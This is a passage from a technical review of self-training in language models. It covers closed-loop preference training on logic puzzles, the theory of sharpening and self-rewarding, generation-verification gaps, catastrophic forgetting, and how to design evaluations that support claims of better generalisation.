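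These studies agree more about the training data. Fine-tuning on varied instructions, adding news summaries to Reddit training and covering the necessary methods all make the training data more similar to the test. Comparisons of training methods that don't hold this similarity constant may attribute an effect of the data to the loss.

Training a model in one domain can also make it worse in others, even as it keeps improving in the first. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested a model every 100 steps during reinforcement learning on mathematics. At the first test, accuracy had risen by 1.74% within the training domain and fallen by 0.31% outside it. The difference continued to grow, and stabilised only after the model had seen all the training data once.

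## Can a model trained on its own judgements solve harder problems?

Harder problems of the same kind need more steps of reasoning, whereas a change of domain alters the subject or style of a task. A model that has only learned a better style will not solve the harder problems. Testing for generalisation to harder problems requires tasks with known answers and adjustable difficulty.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using a strict closed loop in which the model being trained received only the prompts. For comparison, they trained the same models with oracle supervision, in which a program labels answers by checking them against known solutions.

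### Training on easy puzzles, testing on hard ones

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Anna were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight. But then Ben's statement would be true, which would make Anna a knight. Anna must therefore be a knight, so her statement is true and Ben is a knave.

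A puzzle with two people has 4 possible combinations of knights and knaves, and one with eight people has 256. The main experiments trained models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. An answer counted as correct only if it identified everyone correctly. Random guessing would score about 19% on puzzles with two or three people, 5% with four or five, and 1% with six to eight.

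The same model acts as both generator and verifier, with a different prompt for each role. As the generator, it writes eight answers to each puzzle. As the verifier, it checks each answer 16 times and ends each check with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". An answer counts as good if the share of "correct" verdicts reaches a threshold, and as bad if the share of "incorrect" verdicts does. The usual threshold is 0.6, which requires at least 10 of the 16 verdicts. The program discards answers that meet neither condition, pairs good answers with bad ones, and trains the model on the pairs with DPO.

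At first, the verifier was barely better than chance. Given 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones. If each pair combined a random accepted answer with a random rejected one, about 30% of pairs would place a correct answer above an incorrect one, 20% would do the reverse, and the rest would contain two correct or two incorrect answers. This signal is noisy, but it is right more often than wrong. After one round of training, the model accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect answers, which would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs to 53% and lower the share of reversed pairs to 7%.

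### The model's labels against correct labels

The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B after different kinds of training. The curriculum runs had one round of training on puzzles with two or three people, then a second round on puzzles with four or five.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One closed-loop round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
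| Three closed-loop rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Closed-loop curriculum | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| One oracle round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Oracle curriculum | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

On these puzzles, the model got better at harder problems without outside labels. Its best closed-loop score on puzzles with six to eight people was 20.8%, twice its score before training, and came from a run of two rounds. The oracle curriculum reached 28.2%, so the closed loop achieved 59% of the oracle curriculum's gain.

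The fairest comparisons use the same number of rounds for both methods. The closed loop achieved 62% of the oracle's overall gain after one round, and 62% again with the curriculum. Comparing three closed-loop rounds (44.1%) with one oracle round (46.6%) makes the loop look closer to the oracle than it was.

The published best scores are also somewhat inflated, because Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds at each stage and highlighted the one with the highest test score. The third round began with a model that scored 43.3%. One threshold raised the score to 44.1% and the other three lowered it, so improvement had largely stopped after two rounds.

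The harder training puzzles in the curriculum added little. Two closed-loop rounds on the easy puzzles alone gave 43.3% overall and 20.3% on puzzles with six to eight people. Using puzzles with four or five people in the second round gave 44.8% and 20.6%.

The timing of the correct labels mattered more. One closed-loop round followed by one oracle round, both on the easy puzzles, reached 53.2% overall and 30.2% on puzzles with six to eight people, about as good as using the oracle throughout. An oracle round followed by a closed-loop round on harder puzzles reached 48.0% overall at best. If this holds for other tasks, someone with few labelled problems should save them for the last round.

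### Larger and smaller models

In a second version of the loop, the verifier also explains what is wrong with an answer, and the generator revises the answer up to four times. When a revision turns an answer judged incorrect into one judged correct, the two answers form a pair.

With this method, Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one oracle round. On puzzles with six to eight people, it scored 27.5% and the oracle-trained model scored 27.0%. This is the paper's best evidence that a model's own judgements can replace correct labels. However, the oracle round raised the 12B model's score by only 6.1 points, so there was little gain to match. A second oracle round, on harder puzzles, gave the 4B model another 6.7 points, but there was no such run for the 12B model.

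Gemma 3 1B scored 7.8% both before and after training with revisions. The simpler voting method gave between 5.6% and 8.4%, depending on the threshold, and one oracle round gave 12.5%. The model's initial scores of 20.9%, 4.9% and 1.0% on the three groups of puzzles are almost exactly what you would get by guessing, so it had practically no skill to build on. It was also a poor verifier, accepting only 16 of 50 correct answers. Its revisions spoiled about as many answers as they corrected. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 and spoiled 12.

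Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before the loop can work. Size alone does not determine whether a model reaches that level. Qwen2.5 7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B, but either version of the loop raised Qwen's puzzle score by only 2.1 points, from 17.3% to 19.4%. One oracle round raised it to 30.6%, so the closed loop produced 16% of the oracle's gain.

### Smaller gains in mathematics

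The same loop gave much smaller gains with prompts from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of reasoning problems. Many of these problems have no automatically checkable answer, so there was no oracle run. Gemma 3 4B improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a gain of eight problems. It gained 2.9 points on word problems with tables and 2.2 on the puzzles, while its GSM8K score barely changed. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 73.5% to 76.0% on MATH500. Its puzzle score fell from 18.1% to 17.6%, which is within the normal variation between test runs.

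The paper's proposed explanation is that the verifier cannot reliably judge open-ended solutions, although its authors acknowledge that the change of training prompts could also be responsible. One of their checks fits this explanation poorly. On 60 problems, Gemma 3 4B judged 81% to 89% of MATH solutions correctly, depending on its instructions, but only 53% to 60% of puzzle solutions, yet the puzzles produced the larger gains. The check does not refute the explanation, because it did not cover open-ended problems. The model also had less room to improve in mathematics, where it already solved most of the test problems.

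### Sharpening what a model already knows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how training could help a model without giving it new information. The model may be able to recognise good answers that it rarely writes. Their term "sharpening" refers to training that shifts probability towards the answers the model itself rates most highly. This makes existing knowledge easier to reach and saves the computation needed to search through many samples.

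The simplest self-rating is the log-probability of an answer under the starting model. With that as the reward, the exact solution of the RLHF objective becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible answers. Training squares these probabilities and rescales them to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. If each round uses the latest model's probabilities as the new reward, the first answer reaches 98% after three rounds. This helps if the first answer is correct, but if the second is correct, its probability has fallen from 30% to under 2%.

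Sharpening therefore helps on average only if a model's most probable answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and can miss the most probable complete answer. In their theory, sharpening also depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model assigns to good answers. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can work with less coverage.

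If a loop only sharpens a model, pass@1 should rise, but pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, should not. The results for Gemma 3 4B fit this prediction:

| Closed-loop rounds | Puzzles, pass@1 | Puzzles, pass@32 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 93.8 |
| 1 | 40.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 94.2 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 93.8 |
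| 3 | 44.1 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 94.0 |

The puzzle figures are weaker evidence than they look, because lucky guesses play a large part in them. Thirty-two random guesses would include the right answer for about 60% of puzzles, if the test set is split evenly between puzzle sizes from two to eight people. Separate figures for the largest puzzles, where guessing rarely works, would better show whether the model could solve anything new. Guessing is not a problem on MATH500, but a starting score of 94% leaves little room for improvement.

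The boundary between sharpening and new ability also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 3% chance of solving it within 32. If training raised its success rate to one in three, this would look like a new ability at pass@32, even though the model could sometimes solve the problem before training.

### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

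*Self-Improvement in Language Models* analyses a single stage of training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to repeated rounds. In each round, the model samples $n$ pairs of answers, scores them by its own log-probabilities and trains with its previous version as the reference. They describe the starting model's uncertainty by a condition number:

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*_0(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

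where $y^*_0(x)$ is the starting model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 0.1 on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 10.

Their main theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the model, after $T$ rounds, still gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With high probability, and leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

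$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\, q^{(T-1)/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\, n^{1/2}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most probable answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the two most probable answers. The second term in the numerator contains the effect of the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeating the loop can overcome a poor starting model.

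The theorem describes how confident the model becomes and doesn't show that its answers are correct. The favourite answer is the one to which the final model assigns the highest probability, so a model that ended training with 99% probability on a wrong answer to every prompt would satisfy the theorem.

Extra rounds also help less than one might expect from the formula. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the second term cannot exceed the first. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the numerator, however poor the starting model is.

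The proof also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the training loss, that training can reach the ideal model, and that $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 pairs, $\beta$ would be at most about 0.01, and one round at that value would raise every probability to roughly the 101st power before rescaling. Typical experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, which changes the probabilities much less. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model also used written grades rather than log-probabilities, so the theorem does not directly explain its results.

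### When checking is easier than answering

A model's own judgements can improve its answers only if the answers it accepts are better than the ones it writes on average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. If the verifier simply accepts or rejects each answer, then

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of accepted answers} - \text{accuracy of all answers}$$

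Gemma 3 4B accepted 47 of the 100 puzzle answers in the sample above. Of those 47, 26 (55.3%) were correct, compared with 50% of the whole sample, so the gap was 5.3 points.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between all of a model's answers and those it rated highly. They tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question. On school and competition mathematics, the weakest models showed no positive gap under nearly every method of asking them to judge answers. With a suitable method, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the amount of compute used in pretraining.

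The gap also depended on the task. On Natural Questions, which asks for short facts, the gap was below 1 point even for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered 41% of questions correctly. Checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it. This is consistent with the earlier loops, whose MMLU scores hardly changed.

Sudoku is the opposite case, because a finished grid is much easier to check than to produce. The same 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles, and filtering its answers raised accuracy to 25.8%. But a 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

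When they repeated the loop on GSM8K with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every size. Pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. They suggest that the models failed to identify rare correct answers, so training made the models stop producing them. This is worse than in the puzzle experiments, where pass@32 held steady.

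Part of the apparent improvement also came from the models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from their judgement. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models became more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on, and Song and colleagues traced the excess to this formatting effect.

### Progress on easy problems only?

Correct labels do not guarantee progress on harder problems either. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own answers, using known solutions as labels. After fine-tuning each model on the task, they compared repeated fine-tuning on correct answers, repeated DPO, and alternation between the two. All three raised accuracy, but the gains levelled off after four or five rounds.

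To find out what the models had learned, they collected the problems that a later Mistral 7B model solved in a single attempt and the fine-tuned starting model did not. When given up to 64 attempts, the starting model solved nearly all of these problems at least once. The improvement therefore came mostly from choosing a correct answer more reliably, which agrees with the sharpening account even though the labels here came from outside the model.

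Next, they trained on GSM8K's school arithmetic and tested on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with repeated fine-tuning and with the alternating method, but rose with DPO. For each model, they also computed the group disparity:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

This rose with all three methods. Wu, Li and Liu conclude that DPO's better average came from gains on easier problems at the expense of harder ones. They use the term "self-improvement reversal" for the general pattern in which accuracy rises while other abilities decline.

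The change in accuracy on level 5 is more direct evidence of whether a model got worse at hard problems than the change in disparity, which can grow even when the model improves on them. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on level 1 and from 8% to 10% on level 5, the disparity would grow from 0.80 to 0.83.

The closed-loop puzzle runs do not show this reversal. For Gemma 3 4B, the same formula comparing puzzles of two or three people with those of six to eight gives 0.83 before training and 0.73 after the closed-loop curriculum. Performance on the hardest puzzles also improved in absolute terms. The reversal may be absent because large and small puzzles follow the same rules, whereas difficult algebra may need methods that school arithmetic never uses.

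Wu, Li and Liu also found that the models' answers became less varied with each round, and suggest that this may cause the loss of ability on harder problems. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) designed a method called *DIVE* to preserve variety. It keeps answers from earlier rounds available for training, removes extreme outliers, and then selects answers that differ as much as possible from one another. As in the previous experiment, the labels come from known solutions.

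The table compares Mistral 7B with and without these changes, using 50 new answers per question in each round. Variety is the distinct-word-sequence score for correct answers.

| Test | Method | Variety | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | ordinary loop | 0.309 | 71.8 | 97.5 |
| GSM8K | DIVE | 0.448 | 72.2 | 97.2 |
| MATH | ordinary loop | 0.612 | 18.6 | 60.6 |
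| MATH | DIVE | 0.692 | 19.4 | 58.6 |

DIVE made answers more varied without reducing accuracy on a single attempt, but it did not increase the number of problems solved within 50 attempts. More varied solutions to the same problems are evidently not enough to make new problems solvable. In the ordinary loop, variety among correct answers fell by 44% on the easiest questions, where the loss probably matters least, and by 20% on the hardest.

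### Claims that training extends what a model can solve

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen a model if it continues for long enough. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Its training method, like some of the preference loops, periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. In the title of a related 2025 paper, Liu, Diao and colleagues make the stronger claim that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries".

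These gains are much larger than those of the closed loops in mathematics, and they came from a very small model. But higher average accuracy fits both explanations. Gemma 3 4B's puzzle score also rose by 13 points in three rounds, while its pass@32 hardly changed. To show that prolonged training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, researchers would have to compare pass@k before and after training, using many attempts on problems where guessing rarely works. Reinforcement learning of this kind also normally relies on rewards from checkable answers, so even a clear success would be evidence for training with an oracle, not for a closed loop.

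Self-play methods come closer to training a model entirely on its own output. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, a model invents programming problems and then solves them. It needs no human-written problems, but the feedback still comes from outside the model, because a computer runs the code to determine the correct answers.

Qi and colleagues tested two released Absolute Zero models built on Qwen2.5 7B. The general version scored 5.1% on Knights and Knaves and 32.8% on the hardest MATH problems. The standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, without self-play, scored 18.1% and 49.7%. These results give no sign that the Absolute Zero models are unusually good at hard problems. They also do not show that self-play failed, because the models started from Qwen versions without instruction training and the comparison leaves out those starting models.

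The same paper also cites work in which models with only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters improved using training signals they generated themselves. Those results are evidence against a fixed minimum size for self-training, and suggest that the model family and the task matter too.

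## Does training on its own outputs preserve a model's other skills?

Training that improves a model on one kind of task can make it worse at others. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early case in 2022, when they used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but it scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They called this loss an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing in pretraining data, so that training raised both the reward and the probability of the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on.

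Researchers call the loss of other skills during training catastrophic forgetting, and usually measure it as the fall in a model's average score on tasks the training did not target. The strongest argument for self-generated data is that it should cause less forgetting. A model was already likely to give its own answers, so learning from them should change it less than imitating text from another source, and a smaller change should damage its other skills less.

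A model can lose skills even when it trains on its own answers, as InstructGPT did when it was trained with PPO. The argument can therefore only be that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than training on answers from another source.

### Two ways to teach the same task

Suppose a model has to name an even number below ten. One training set contains the model's own answers with the odd numbers removed. The other comes from a writer who always answers 8.

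| Answer | Before training | After training on its own correct answers | After training on the writer's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The model learns the task perfectly from either set. But training on its own answers only doubles the probability of each correct number, while training on the writer's answers multiplies the probability of 8 by ten and reduces the probability of 2, which was also correct, to zero. The KL divergence from the starting model is $\log 2 = 0.69$ in the first case and $\log 10 = 2.30$ in the second.

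No other way of solving the task perfectly would move the model less than 0.69. Let $p$ be the starting distribution, $S$ the set of accepted answers, and $q$ any distribution that produces only accepted answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $q$ is the starting distribution with the unacceptable answers filtered out. The second term is the smallest possible shift. It is 0.69 for a model that is right half the time and 4.61 for one that is right once in a hundred attempts, so even training a model on its own answers can require a large shift on a task it nearly always fails.

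The proof doesn't require the accepted answers to be correct, so a filter that accepts false answers also yields the closest distribution that satisfies it. But the proof covers only the task being trained, and experiments are needed to test whether a small change on that task protects other skills.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They used either GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, or supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had not written itself. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. The researchers ran each method dozens of times with different settings to compare the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and performance on other tasks. As accuracy on the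 new task rose, the GRPO models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Scores fell for the models trained with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

To find out what determined the amount of forgetting, they used a small image classifier that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to label digits and items of clothing, and then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different distributions solved the task. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the total change in its weights explained only 34%. When the training labels came from the perfect distribution closest to the model's original one, ordinary fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

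For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger shift on one task disrupts others.

They also tested SimPO, a relative of DPO, on the chemistry questions, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers from other sources. The model forgot about as much as it did with supervised fine-tuning, so a preference loss evidently doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Fine-tuning on fresh correct answers from the current model had similar results to GRPO. They did not try SimPO on pairs generated by the model being trained, which would have been the closest test of the training loops in this literature.

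### Self-generated answers can go out of date

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the training answers more finely. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions, MMLU, or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average fall in scores across the other two tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests.

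With Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered the average on the other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and the average on the other tasks by 0.2. On Countdown, GRPO raised the score by 60.4 points and the average on the other tasks by only 0.5. The model kept its other skills but barely improved at them, so this result doesn't support a claim that it improved in general.

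For the smaller models, another version of fine-tuning used the starting model's own answers, after a program removed the incorrect ones. The table shows the average number of points lost on other tasks.

| Model | Training task | Outside answers | Starting model's own answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
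| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

In half of these cases, the model forgot more when trained on its own answers than on another model's. This seriously weakens the simple argument that self-generated text is safe because the model was already likely to write it. One likely reason is that the answers were on-policy only at the start of training, which then kept pushing the model towards the same fixed texts.

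Two Qwen models forgot little or nothing when they generated new answers at the start of every epoch, and they did at least about as well on the trained task as they did with outside answers. Most preference loops also collect new answers every round, so they are closer to this setup than to the one in the table. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Chen and colleagues conclude that the freshness of the data explains most of GRPO's advantage.

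Their results fit the distance account less well. Across the smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so KL divergence explains about 27% of the variation. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on its own MMLU answers moved it a third as far as training on outside answers, but caused more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also describes a model that moved further under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, yet kept more of its earlier skills. KL divergence is a rough guide to forgetting, and a low value does not guarantee that other skills are intact.

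A model can also write text that is untypical of it. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.2 3B to solve school arithmetic problems with particular strategies, such as working backwards. They then fine-tuned it on one correct solution per problem, with the strategy prompt removed, and its average score on six harder mathematics tests fell from 11.1% to 9.3%. Fine-tuning on its ordinary correct solutions raised the average to 13.0%.

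Some outside text is closer than other outside text to what a model would write itself. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The fine-tuned Qwen model even scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions outside the training domain, than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

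### Was the learning rate to blame?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting comes from a poorly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They reran the MMLU experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where training on outside answers had caused the largest losses. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain on MMLU with essentially no loss on other tasks. When Qwen 2.5 7B was trained to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the gain on the new task by 1.0 point and the loss on other tasks by 9.3 points.

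Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate, and reported less forgetting but lower accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. The rerun suggests that they had not searched widely enough. This criticism applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, because they compared the best results from many settings.

Joshi and colleagues also tested an on-policy method, in which a copy of the model that can see a worked answer guides the model's own attempt. This method worked across a wider range of settings than supervised fine-tuning, but it also caused severe forgetting when they chose settings only for performance on the new task. On-policy data therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but careful tuning can achieve much the same with answers the model didn't write.

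### Verified answers and preferences

The main experiments in favour of on-policy data all used rewards that a program could verify. With such rewards, GRPO stops learning once every sampled answer is correct, because the rewards no longer differ. Preference loops usually lack this stopping point, which matters for retention. A reward model or judge can nearly always rank one good answer above another, so the loop keeps finding pairs and the model keeps changing.

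Training on fresh samples is not enough to protect untargeted skills when the reward is a learned preference. In the loops described earlier, the Self-Rewarding task scores fell, and the length-penalised DPO run and the iterative DPO run in the SPPO paper both lost accuracy on GSM8K while training on fresh samples. These models might have lost more if they had imitated outside answers, but no control run tested that.

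Training with verified rewards does not always preserve other skills either. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that a model trained only on reasoning rewards performed worse than its starting version after 100 iterations. By contrast, *VerIF* (2025) found that reinforcement learning for following instructions caused no general decline and raised scores on GSM8K and MT-Bench.

An experiment on DPO offers some indirect support for training on self-generated pairs. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, sorted human preference pairs by how strongly the starting model already favoured one answer over the other, per token. Training on the most evenly matched pairs lowered general benchmark scores by 0.08 points, compared with 0.84 for a group with a much larger difference. Both groups improved accuracy on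 new preference pairs by 3.33 points. Two answers sampled from one model will usually be fairly evenly matched in this sense. However, all the losses were small, and the pairs did not come from the model.

The closest direct test is in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which used preference training on self-generated data to update a model's factual knowledge. The model's average score on the six leaderboard tasks fell about an eighth as much during preference training as during the continued pretraining before it. But half of the preference data was general pairs that the experimenters added to prevent forgetting, much as OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. The paper does not separate their effect from that of the self-generated pairs.

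### Self-training from topic names alone

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a closed loop. Its method, OPST, gives Google's small Gemma 4 models only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question, reasoning and an answer. It must then reach the same answer from the question alone and from a paraphrase. OPST drops questions the model already answers consistently.

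During training, the model answers the question without being given the earlier reasoning. A second copy, whose weights are a running average of the model's, is given that reasoning. At every token of the new answer, training moves the model's probabilities towards the second copy's. All the questions, answers and feedback come from the model, but this is not preference optimisation because there are no preference pairs.

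Sick and colleagues compared three ways of using the same self-generated data. Imitation fine-tunes the model on the generated answers, GRPO rewards the model for agreeing with them, and OPST only shows them to the second copy. The table gives average scores on tasks the topics were meant to cover: MMLU, GPQA and HellaSwag, plus GSM8K when the model could reason in writing first.

| Model | Start | Imitation | GRPO | OPST |
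|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, no written reasoning | 38.3 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| E2B, with reasoning | 58.4 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| E4B, no written reasoning | 46.1 | 50.9 | 47.3 | 52.2 |
| E4B, with reasoning | 71.3 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 |

OPST had the best average in every row. Part of its lead may come from the averaged weights, which scored 1.8 points higher on MMLU than the unaveraged model. OPST was also less sensitive than imitation to mistakes in the generated answers. When the experimenters turned off the filters and made three quarters of the answers wrong, OPST lost 1.9 points on MMLU and stayed above the starting model, while imitation lost 5.7 and ended below it. This is encouraging for loops in which a model must rely on its own labels.

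GRPO also learned from the model's own samples, yet on average it did no better than imitation, and on E4B it did worse. Fresh samples evidently do not make up for a weak training signal. However, these scores measure improvement on the chosen topics, and measuring retention requires tests on other tasks. Sick and colleagues report such tests only for OPST on the smaller model, after training on combinations of topics. GPQA counts as an outside task here because these runs did not use its topics.

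| Training topics | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | MATH-500 | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.8 | 39.1 | 56.5 | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| MMLU and HellaSwag | 30.3 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 51.8 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag and GSM8K | 31.3 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 45.5 |
| MMLU and GSM8K | 28.8 | 44.5 | 64.1 | 52.7 | 47.5 |
| All three | 29.3 | 45.3 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 44.4 |

The average score rose for every combination, even when mathematics scores fell. With all three sets of topics, the average rose by 0.8 points while the MATH-500 score fell by 4.9. With MMLU and HellaSwag topics, the MATH-500 score fell by 8.5 points, which is hard to attribute to chance on a test of 500 problems.

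Scores on the other tests had less room to fall, since the model began at chance on Winogrande and barely above chance on GPQA. MATH-500 was the only outside task on which the model began with a substantial score, and that score fell for three of the four combinations, so these results only weakly support the claim that the model kept its other skills.

The gains of 4 to 6 points on ARC-Challenge are better evidence of actual improvement on an untargeted task. The MMLU score also rose by 5.1 points when the training included none of its topics. But the model answered both tests without written reasoning, and it already scored 69.9% on MMLU with written reasoning, compared with 37.5% without. It may mainly have learned to give answers directly when it could already reach them by reasoning.

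The experiment cannot show whether OPST preserved other skills better than imitation and GRPO did, because it has no scores for those two methods on the same outside tests. Running the tests on the imitation and GRPO models would be a simple way to find out.

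## What evaluation would support a claim of better generalisation?

Papers in this literature often report a real gain but, like the OPST experiment, omit the comparisons that would rule out simpler explanations. To plan a good evaluation, researchers mostly need to list these explanations before training starts and add a run or measurement to test each one.

The running example is an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Its developers plan to train it for three rounds on its own ranked answers, and hope to show that it improves on tasks that this training doesn't cover.

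### Write down the claim first

"Better generalisation" could mean any of the five things described earlier. The developers should choose one and record it with the tasks, the baseline and the smallest change that would matter. They might write: "After three rounds, the model's average accuracy on eight named tasks will be at least 2 points higher than before the first round."

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to improve. The Self-Rewarding model's five-task average fell, held level or rose slightly, depending on which of three baselines it was compared with. Naming the baseline in advance removes the suspicion that researchers picked the most flattering one afterwards.

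To claim that the model keeps its other skills, the developers should name the largest loss they would accept, such as 1 point, and show that the data rule out a larger one. Finding no significant drop proves little, because a small test would rarely detect one.

### Tasks that nobody looks at

If developers use a task's scores to choose the learning rate, $\beta$ or the checkpoint to release, the task is no longer held out, even if none of its questions are in the training data. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and their measured scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. On average, the highest-scoring one will look about 2 points better than it is.

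*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical way to avoid this. Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama 3.1 and trained in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on pairs that included the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For every skill except safety, the team used some tests during development and set others aside, without looking at the scores on those unseen tests until they had finished developing the models. They also designed the prompts for the unseen tests separately, so that a model could not do well just by learning the format of the development tests.

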